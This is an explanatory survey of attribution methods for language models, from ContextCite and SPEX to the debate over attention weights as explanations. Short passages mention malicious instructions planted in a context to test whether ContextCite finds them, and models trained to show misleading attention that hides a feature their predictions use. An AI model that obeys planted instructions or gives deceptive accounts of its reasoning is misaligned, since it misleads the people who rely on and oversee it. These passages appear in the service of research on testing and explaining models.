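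The experiments suggest that the combination works better than its parts. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 9.78 on a test of how much the output changes when the important tokens are weakened. The curvature term alone scored 2.89, and no partial version exceeded 4.31. With equal weights, the ranking of words also stayed fairly stable between active and passive versions of a sentence, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.70 when $\beta = 0$ and 0.54 when $\gamma = 0$. A further test measured whether the scores fell on the relevant evidence in a passage, but two GPT models, not people, had labelled that evidence.

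Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long to run as gradient or removal methods. On one A100 processor, 1,000 examples took 455 seconds at 512 tokens each and 1,230 seconds at 2,048. A faster approximation of the Hessian cut the 512-token time to 330 seconds with little loss of quality. Replacing the Hessian with squared gradients cut it to 240 seconds but lowered the deletion score from 0.61 to 0.52. The main experiments compared HETA with nine other methods, but not with CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so they don't show whether second derivatives offer any advantage over relevance propagation.

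## Removing words and passages to explain generated text

Most removal methods need only the probabilities a model assigns to its output, so unlike gradients and relevance propagation, they work without access to the model's internals. They suit the common case in which someone asks a language model a question about several supplied documents and wants to know which passage led to the answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task *context attribution* and distinguishes passages that caused an answer from passages that support it. Removal methods look for passages that caused the answer, even if they don't support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong date, that sentence caused the answer, though nothing in the text supports the date.

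### Unit, replacement and target

The unit removed can be a token, word, sentence or passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly scored sentences. When they scored single words on a reading-comprehension dataset, the scores predicted the effects of removal less well. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many individual words, and that words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

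The simplest way to remove a passage is to delete it, but this can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John instead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces each removed word with a mask token, which keeps the gap visible but may give the model an input unlike those it was trained on. ReAGent, one of the methods tested in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), fills the gap with text predicted by a second language model. The result reads more naturally, but the second model may guess the missing information and put it back.

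When the target is a whole answer, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Attribution methods often use the logarithm, $\log p(R \mid C, Q)$, where $C$ is the context, $Q$ the question and $R$ the answer. This score depends on the exact wording of the answer. If removing a word or passage makes the model more likely to write "She works as a vet" than "Mara is a vet", the score changes, even though the meaning is the same.

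A *contrastive target* compares the answer with a specific alternative $R'$:

$$f = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R' \mid C, Q)$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.3 as the location of a meeting. Removing the sentence "The meeting is in France" lowers these probabilities to 0.06 and 0.03. The sentence's leave-one-out score is log 10, or about 2.3, when the target is "Paris". When the target is "Paris" against "Lyon", the score is 0, because "Paris" is still twice as likely as "Lyon". The sentence therefore explains why the model named a French city, but not why it ranked Paris above Lyon. The verb test by Arras and colleagues also used a target that compares two words.

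### Fitting a surrogate to random removals

A *surrogate model* learns from removals of many units at once, unlike leave-one-out. LIME, a 2016 method, made this approach well known. It explains a classifier's prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. ContextCite adapts the approach to generated answers in five steps.

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences and draw random subsets, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2. A list $v$ of ones and zeros records which sentences remain.
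2. For each subset, compute the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. Convert each probability to a *logit*, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, but logits have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
4. Fit a linear model with an intercept $b$ and one coefficient $w_j$ per sentence.
5. Use the coefficients as the scores.

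The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. With $m$ subsets, it finds the $b$ and $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

The penalty sets the smallest coefficients to exactly zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences.

In an invented example, a model receives three source sentences: (A) "Mara works as a vet." (B) "Her practice is in Leeds." (C) "She has two brothers." Asked what Mara does and where, the model answers "Mara is a vet in Leeds." Three sentences have only eight subsets, few enough to try them all.

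| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | −7.0 |
| C | 0.001 | −6.8 |
| B | 0.043 | −3.1 |
| B and C | 0.047 | −3.0 |
| A | 0.109 | −2.1 |
| A and C | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| A and B | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| A, B and C | 0.881 | 2.0 |

Without a penalty, each coefficient is the average logit with the sentence minus the average without it. For A, the averages are −0.025 and −4.975, so its score is 4.95. B scores 3.95 and C scores 0.10. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ moves each coefficient towards zero by up to 0.2, which leaves 4.75, 3.75 and 0. The linear model fits well because A and B supply different words of the answer, and the log-probabilities of those words add up.

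ContextCite gives every subset equal weight, whereas LIME gives more weight to subsets close to the full input. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, chooses weights that make the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A subset that keeps $|v|$ of the $d$ sentences gets the weight

$$\pi(v) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|v|} \, |v| \, (d - |v|)}$$

With ten sentences, Kernel SHAP gives a subset that keeps one or nine of them 70 times the weight of a subset that keeps five. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all subsets equally identified more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP did, especially with few runs.

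Thirty-two runs were usually enough, even for one context of 98 sentences. According to a theorem on sparse regression, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. The 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, though they can run in parallel and be reused to explain every statement in the answer.

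### Testing ContextCite against simpler methods

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures. The *top-k drop* is the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the $k$ sentences with the highest scores:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{\setminus \text{top-}k}, Q)$$

In the example about Mara, removing A lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.047, a top-1 drop of about 2.9.

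The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, tests whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. For each test subset, one adds up the scores $a_j$ of the sentences that remain and compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big( \big\{ f(v_i) \big\}, \; \big\{ \textstyle\sum_j a_j v_{ij} \big\} \Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which depends only on order. The subsets {B, C}, {A} and {A, B} have predicted sums of 3.75, 4.75 and 8.5 and probabilities of 0.047, 0.109 and 0.881. Both the sums and the probabilities increase in this order, so the LDS is 1.

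Experiments compared ContextCite with leave-one-out and three baselines that need less computation, using text generated by Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. The first of the three baselines added up attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers, the second took the norm of the gradient, and the third measured how similar each source sentence was in meaning to the generated statement. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline across the datasets and models. Attention came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The later method AT2 addresses this weakness by learning how much each attention head should count.

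These measures favour methods based on removal. The LDS tests ContextCite on the same kind of random subsets it was fitted to. Leave-one-out gives the best possible top-1 drop by definition, but it needs a model run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences. In another comparison, gradient times input did worse than the gradient norm, the reverse of what Jantsch and colleagues found for tokens.

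Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the context, so that they had a known cause to look for. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one of its apparent errors, it attributed Phi-3-mini's refusal to summarise an article about a town in New York mainly to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. However, the model refused even without the planted text.

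### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both give 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The logit of the answer "1932" is −4 with neither passage and 3 with either or both. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0, as it did with "wonderful" and "superb" in the film review.

A linear surrogate fitted to all four subsets gives each passage a coefficient of 3.5, with an intercept of −2.25. The coefficients reflect that both passages matter, but the surrogate predicts that removing A will lower the logit from 4.75 to 1.25, while the real logit stays at 3. Passages that supply separate, equally important facts could have the same coefficients, so these scores don't show that one passage would have been enough.

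More copies make the problem worse. With ten copies of the fact and all possible subsets, each coefficient falls to about 0.014, while each Shapley value is 0.7. With only 32 random subsets, there is a 97% chance that every subset contains at least one copy. The answer then stays likely in every run, so the runs provide no evidence that any of the ten passages matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when many sources repeat the same information. They advise users to set aside a few runs and check how well the surrogate predicts them.

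Redundancy is common enough to affect practical tests. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long documents that include charts and page images. In 41–56% of cases where a fact appears more than once, masking a single region makes that region look unnecessary, although removing every copy changes the answer. *Jevidence* (2026) reports a similar failure on text. Leave-one-out finds human-marked evidence when removing one marked unit changes the prediction, but not when the evidence is redundant. The proposed alternative, which trains a model on leave-one-out scores, agrees with the human annotations better than those scores do, though this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

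Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, try to prevent repetition from inflating a passage's importance. They score each unit by the information it provides about the output beyond what the other units provide. They prove that two exact copies both score zero under this formula, as they do under leave-one-out. This result conflicts with their analogy of asking several people for directions, in which the first person should get most of the credit if the second repeats the same directions.

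A score near zero can also mean that the model answered from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this by changing a value, such as a date, in all the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If the model still gave the original value, they concluded that it had relied on memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation.

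Abbas and colleagues then checked whether leave-one-out scores could have identified those claims. They measured how often a method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more likely to come from memory than a randomly chosen claim based on the passages. Guessing gives 0.5, and leave-one-out reached only 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Comparing the model's predictions at the exact disputed token with and without the whole context gave an average of 0.79. They consider even this method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew, which may differ from what it used.

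*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that turns leave-one-out scores into labels. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total. With $k$ passages, it labels a passage as used if its share is at least $1/k$, and otherwise assigns the information mainly to memory. If two passages state the same fact and no other passage has a positive score, the rule assigns the answer to memory even when the answer came from the context. The rule can also label a passage as used when its effect was tiny, because shares average $1/k$ and so at least one passage reaches the threshold whenever any score is positive.

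### Scoring combinations of sentences

A more informative explanation of the bridge example includes a term for the two passages together. The logit is $-4 + 7a + 7b - 7ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second passages, respectively, are present and 0 if they are absent. When both are present, the last term cancels the 7 from the second passage, so it adds nothing once the first is there.

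The *Shapley interaction index* measures this effect in longer texts by averaging over the other units that may be present:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S) \big]$$

For the two passages, the index is 3 − 3 − 3 + (−4) = −7. A positive index means that two units together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, as when a question requires facts from both. A negative index can mean that the units are redundant, but it can also mean that one reverses the other, as in "not good", where the index is −3.5. The reader also needs the individual effects to tell these cases apart.

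The number of combinations grows quickly. A text of 128 sentences has 341,376 groups of three, and methods that examine every group become impractical beyond about 20 units. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It writes the output as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

where $S$ is the set of units kept and $F(T)$ is a coefficient for the combination $T$. In the bridge example, $F$ is 1.25 for the empty set and −1.75 for {A}, {B} and {A, B}. These four numbers reproduce all four outputs exactly. Dropping the one for {A, B} gives the linear surrogate, with its incorrect prediction of 4.75 for the full context. Shapley values and interaction indices follow from the coefficients by simple formulas.

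SPEX finds the large coefficients without testing every combination. It chooses removal patterns that produce sums of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then shifts the patterns, which flips the sign of that coefficient or leaves it unchanged, depending on which units are in its combination $T$. The sequence of signs identifies $T$, much as an error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy signal.

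Kang and colleagues report that, on long inputs, SPEX reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for single units did. For one question with a context of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations only list sentences, so they can confirm which ones matter but not how the model combined them. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

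SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five units in an input of 100, compared with ContextCite's 32 runs for a simpler explanation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that when a combination of several units mattered, smaller combinations of the same units usually mattered too, and they used this to reduce the number of runs about tenfold. Decision trees learn such patterns efficiently, so ProxySPEX fits a set of trees to the model's outputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough in their tests.

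ProxySPEX reproduced outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Compared with SPEX, it cut total computing time by a factor of about three to five, a smaller reduction than in the number of runs. The method is less reliable when a combination matters but its parts do not, for example when a model responds only if exactly one of two words is present. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than a list of scores.

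### Long answers and written reasoning

Another difficulty is that ContextCite can miss a source passage's indirect influence on a sentence in a long answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite measures its probability given the context and the first sentence. Removing the source passage about his birth has little effect on this probability, because the first sentence still contains the year. The passage's direct score is therefore close to zero, even though it influenced the age through the first sentence.

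Walker and Ewetz add up direct and indirect influence in an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the sentences of the prompt and the answer. Edges run from earlier sentences to later generated ones. Any attribution method can supply the initial scores. The researchers set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the weights of the edges into each generated sentence add up to 1. The influence along a path is the product of its weights, and the total influence is the sum over all paths. If $A$ is the matrix of edge weights and $I$ the identity matrix, the totals are

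$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A (I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths with one sentence in between, and so on. The sum is finite because edges only run forward.

In the age example, suppose the prompt gives the year of birth in one sentence and the current year, 2024, in another. The generated sentence "He was born in 1990" gets 0.9 of its weight from the birth sentence and 0.1 from the current-year sentence. "He is 34 years old" gets 0.1 from the birth sentence, 0.4 from the current-year sentence and 0.5 from the first generated sentence. By the direct scores alone, the current year is four times as important as the year of birth. Adding the indirect influence through the first generated sentence gives the birth sentence a total of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and the current-year sentence 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

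Walker and Ewetz tested the graphs on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, with five attribution methods. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic word problems and had the models solve them. They measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. The table gives the results for the two larger models.

| Initial scores | Llama 3 8B: direct | Llama 3 8B: all paths | Qwen 3 8B: direct | Qwen 3 8B: all paths |
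|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, answer probability | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |
| Sentence removal, whole next-token distribution | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.406 | 0.399 |

Across all four models, adding paths improved 17 of 20 results, by an average of 40%. The gains were largest for removal methods, and all three losses involved integrated gradients. The measure assumes that a model relies about equally on every sentence a person would need, which may not be true.

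In tests that deleted sentences from the prompt, including paths made the probability of the original output fall faster in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic and in all 40 on two other datasets with the larger models. The average improvements were 16% and 11%, respectively. The researchers did not compare the graphs with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

The graph's simplifications matter when someone uses it to justify an answer. Because the weights add up to 1, the prompt receives full credit even for an answer that came mostly from the model's memory. Setting negative scores to zero hides sentences that counted against the answer. Multiplying weights assumes that a sentence passes on influence from its sources in fixed proportions. If "Ana was born in 1990" takes the name from one source and the year from another, a later calculation of her age uses only the year, but the graph still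 credits the source of the name. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

The graph also can't show reasoning that the model did not write down. A model might work out a sum while processing the question and then write three steps that lead to the result. The graph has no node for the unwritten calculation, so the calculation's effect appears as a direct edge from the question to the answer, or as credit for a written step that repeats the result. Removing that step could still lower the answer's probability because the step states the result. A high score shows that the later text depended on the step, but not that the model solved the problem there. Similarly, if an applicant's name influences a loan decision without appearing in the written reasoning, the graph may link the name to the decision, but it can't show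 what the model inferred from the name.

### Averaging over alternatives and working from text alone

Instead of deleting a token, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $P$ and a response $R$, the score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \log \frac{p(R \mid P)}{\sum_{w} p(R \mid P_{i \to w}) \, p(w \mid P_{\setminus i})}$$

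Here $P_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in position $i$, and $p(w \mid P_{\setminus i})$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to take the later tokens into account. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.8 with the original token and 0.1 with any other, and the original token has a probability of 0.2 given the rest of the prompt. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and the score is log(0.8/0.24), or about 1.2.

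This approach avoids an arbitrary replacement, but it gives low scores to predictable tokens. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% likely, its score can't exceed about 0.01, even if changing the token would reverse the answer. A fact stated twice therefore also tends to score low. The exact calculation also has to consider every vocabulary token at each position. Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models on seven prompts. In one case, a negative score for part of the word "Passage" suggested that a different word would suit the response better, and replacing it with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer.

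Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) handle this case by training a network on a model's prompts and responses to score how well a prompt and response fit together. They use the scores to train a second network, which selects the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen part of the response. Once trained, the second network needs no further calls to the original model. They describe the results as observational, not causal, meaning that a prompt sentence may fit a response well even if removing it would have changed nothing.

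## Attention weights as explanations: the evidence for and against

Unlike removal and gradient scores, attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already computes them to make its prediction. They are positive and add up to 1, so they are easy to read as each word's share of responsibility for the prediction. In early translation models, they often linked an output word to the source word it translated, and researchers soon presented attention heatmaps as explanations of many other models.

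Most of the studies that questioned this practice used a text classifier with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, usually an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The network produces a state $h_t$ at each word, the attention layer gives each state a weight $\alpha_t$, and an output layer classifies the weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big( \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t \Big)$$

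Here $\theta$ is the output layer's learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Each attention weight multiplies a state, which may contain information from many words. In "not good", the state at "good" may include the effect of "not". A heatmap would then highlight "good" even though the evidence came from both words.

Different weights can also lead to the same prediction. Suppose three states give scores of 3, 1 and 2 on their own. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give a score of 2, and so do the weights (0, 0, 1), but the two heatmaps highlight entirely different words.

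### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers on seven datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. They also tested models on question answering and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should rank words in roughly the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do.

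They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%, $\tau$ is 0.4. For the LSTM models, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

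Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the LSTM mixing information between words, and less from attention itself.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that neither gradients nor leave-one-out provide a ground truth, and that the many irrelevant words in a long text can lower the rank correlation $\tau$ by adding noise. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on every dataset except the inference one, leave-one-out agreed more with gradients than with attention. Attention therefore measured something different from the other two methods, although the correlations alone can't show which of the three best describes the model.

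### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second expectation was that different attention weights should produce different predictions. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was small in many cases, even when the original weights had concentrated on a few words.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's original weights while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the model put a high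 weight on "waste" and predicted a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Moving the attention to other words, including "was", left the prediction at 0.01.

Patients with diabetes were an exception because a few words in their notes strongly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction considerably.

### Erasing the states with the most attention

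In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether attention weights identify the states that matter to the rest of the model, not how those states relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the output layer again. Their models chose among five or ten classes to sort questions by topic and predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews.

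The first test used models whose final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. In only 8% to 12%, erasing the top sentence changed the class and erasing the random one did not. Redundancy may partly explain why so few predictions changed, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

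Serrano and Smith erased states one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They compared this order with one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order in more than half of the documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

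The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it contains information that the attention weight alone does not. In the formula above, the gradient of the score before $\sigma$ with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $\theta \cdot h_t$, which measures what the state would contribute per unit of weight.

In many of the recurrent models that attended to individual words, the researchers had to erase a large share of the text before the predicted class changed. Even an accurate explanation is of little use to a reader if it needs hundreds of words. In models that didn't mix information between words, far fewer erasures were enough, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for their simple layer.

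### A reply in four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the part of the model that computes them. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, the model's prediction, and was likely to succeed.

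Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. They retrained the LSTM models with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. On two news datasets, learned attention improved the score by less than 0.01. They concluded that these datasets can't be used to test whether attention weights explain predictions, and dropped them.

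Wiegreffe and Pinter's second test measured how much attention weights vary without deliberate manipulation. They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were fairly stable on the film-review sentences in SST. On the records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. In the fourth test, they trained a complete second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while making its attention differ as much as possible. This produced the adversarial weights in the last row of the table below.

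| Network and weights (F1) | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Single-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single-word network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
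| Single-word network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The single-word network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words. The result is weaker evidence about which words the LSTM used, because an LSTM could compute its prediction first and then attend to words that match it, and those weights would also help another network.

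The adversarial models succeeded, though less dramatically than the text-by-text search. On IMDb, one reached an average divergence of 0.405 from the original attention while its predictions changed by only 0.014 and its F1 score stayed at 0.906. On SST, the adversarial LSTM behind the last row of the table still scored 0.815, but its weights were nearly useless to the single-word network. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the adversarial weights are worse explanations than the original ones. The result also supports their opponents' case, because it shows that an LSTM can classify well while attending to words that carry little information on their own.

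### Can two explanations both be right?

Jain and Wallace argued that if a model makes the same prediction whether its attention falls on "waste" or on "was", the two words cannot both be responsible for that prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

Whether this answer works depends on why the alternative weights give the same prediction. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", attention to either word may be enough, and a heatmap that highlights only "wonderful" is incomplete but accurate. But if the state at "was" leads to a negative prediction because the LSTM has carried information there from "waste", a heatmap that highlights "was" identifies the wrong word. The search for alternative weights can't distinguish these two cases. Attention gives better results in models that don't mix information between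 words, which suggests that the second case is common in recurrent networks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that alternative attention weights are a problem for anyone who wants a single faithful account of a model. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation, which is not enough to justify a decision. A developer could also use attention to deceive people. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2019) trained models to produce misleading attention weights that hid a feature the predictions still relied on.

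### Why not attribute to the input directly?

Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the dispute had overlooked a simpler option, which is to use methods such as gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out. Most of the researchers involved wanted to know which input words mattered most, usually on behalf of a developer who needs a faithful answer. These methods are designed for that question and cover the whole computation from input to output. An attention weight describes only one step in the middle, after the states have mixed and before later layers transform the result. Researchers who judge attention by its agreement with gradients might as well use the gradients. Attention would save them little computation, since a gradient takes only one backward pass.

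Bastings and Filippova conclude that no argument can be made for using attention for this purpose. That seems too strong, since averaged attention weights outperformed integrated gradients in tests by Jantsch and colleagues. A method designed for this purpose can still give poor results, and Bastings and Filippova themselves warn that some of the methods they prefer are unreliable.

They also doubt that text classification was the right test. Setting all attention weights equal makes a translation model much worse, whereas random weights barely affect text classifiers, so attention may be more informative where the model depends on it more. Even in translation, though, input attribution matched words to their translations better than attention did in one comparison they cite.

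### Removing the part of attention that has no effect

The problem of alternative weights can also be shown mathematically for transformers. Let $a$ be one row of attention weights over $n$ tokens, and let $T$ be the matrix of vectors that these weights multiply, so the head's output is $aT$. If a nonzero vector $z$ satisfies $zT = 0$ and its entries sum to 0, then $a + z$ gives the same output and still sums to 1. Such vectors always exist when $n$ exceeds the length of the head's value vectors by more than 1. For a head with value vectors of length 128 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the weights could move slightly in at least 871 independent directions without changing the head's output.

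Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, dispute the conclusion that attention can't explain a prediction. They subtract the part of the attention weights $a$ that has no effect on the output, so all weights that give the same output reduce to a single version, which they call efficient attention. They claim that efficient weights are never negative and add up to 1, like ordinary attention weights.

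A small example shows that efficient weights can be negative. Suppose three tokens have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2, and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The output is 0.03. Changing the weights along the direction (1, −2, 1) has no effect on the output, and removing their component in that direction leaves weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still add up to 1 and give an output of 0.03, but one is negative, and the second token's weight has risen from 1% to 33%. Efficient attention therefore can't be read as a cleaner record of where the head attended.

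The method also removes less ambiguity than Naim and Asher suggest. It gives one set of weights for each head output, but different head outputs can lead to the same prediction, especially in a binary classifier, which reduces the whole output vector to one number.

Naim and Asher used the same kind of small classifier as Wiegreffe and Pinter, and four of the same datasets. Efficient weights gave nearly the same predictions as the original weights, as the algebra implies, with a typical difference of 0.02 to 0.03. To show that different efficient weights produce different predictions, Naim and Asher replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$. For a review of 179 words, this raises the sum of the weights from 1 to 178. The predictions changed, but the much larger sum may be the reason.

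Defenders of attention weights as explanations also argue, more generally, that attention must help to cause the output because transformers would perform much worse without it. This is true of the attention layers as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the size of a weight shows how much a word mattered.

### What the weights leave out

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for gradient and LIME scores in a transformer classifier with one layer. With a single head and a long text in which no word repeats, the LIME score of the word at position $t$ is approximately

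$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2} \, W_\ell \big( \alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t} \big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the word's value vector and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The terms with $h$ belong to the placeholder token that LIME substitutes for a removed word. The formula includes the value vector and the output layer as well as the attention weight $\alpha_t$, but an attention heatmap shows only the weights.

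Suppose three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their values of $W_\ell v_t$ are 0, −2 and 4, and the placeholder's effect is negligible. The words then contribute 0, −0.6 and 0.4 to the output. The word with the most attention contributes nothing, the next one lowers the output, and only the word with the least attention raises it.

Lopardo and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a real review. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether they averaged the weights over the heads or took the maximum, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did. They proved their formulas only for a single layer without residual connections. Deeper models transform the output of attention many more times, so there is little reason to expect their attention weights to be more informative.

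### A human study of heatmaps

Even an accurate heatmap may not help people. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, randomly assigned 180 people without a background in computer vision to nine groups and showed them a network's classifications of bird photographs. One group saw no explanations, five each saw a different type of heatmap, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as the concepts behind a prediction or the changes to an image that would have altered the prediction. The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

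The groups that saw heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group without explanations, but the groups that saw concepts or altered images did. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 on average, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations.

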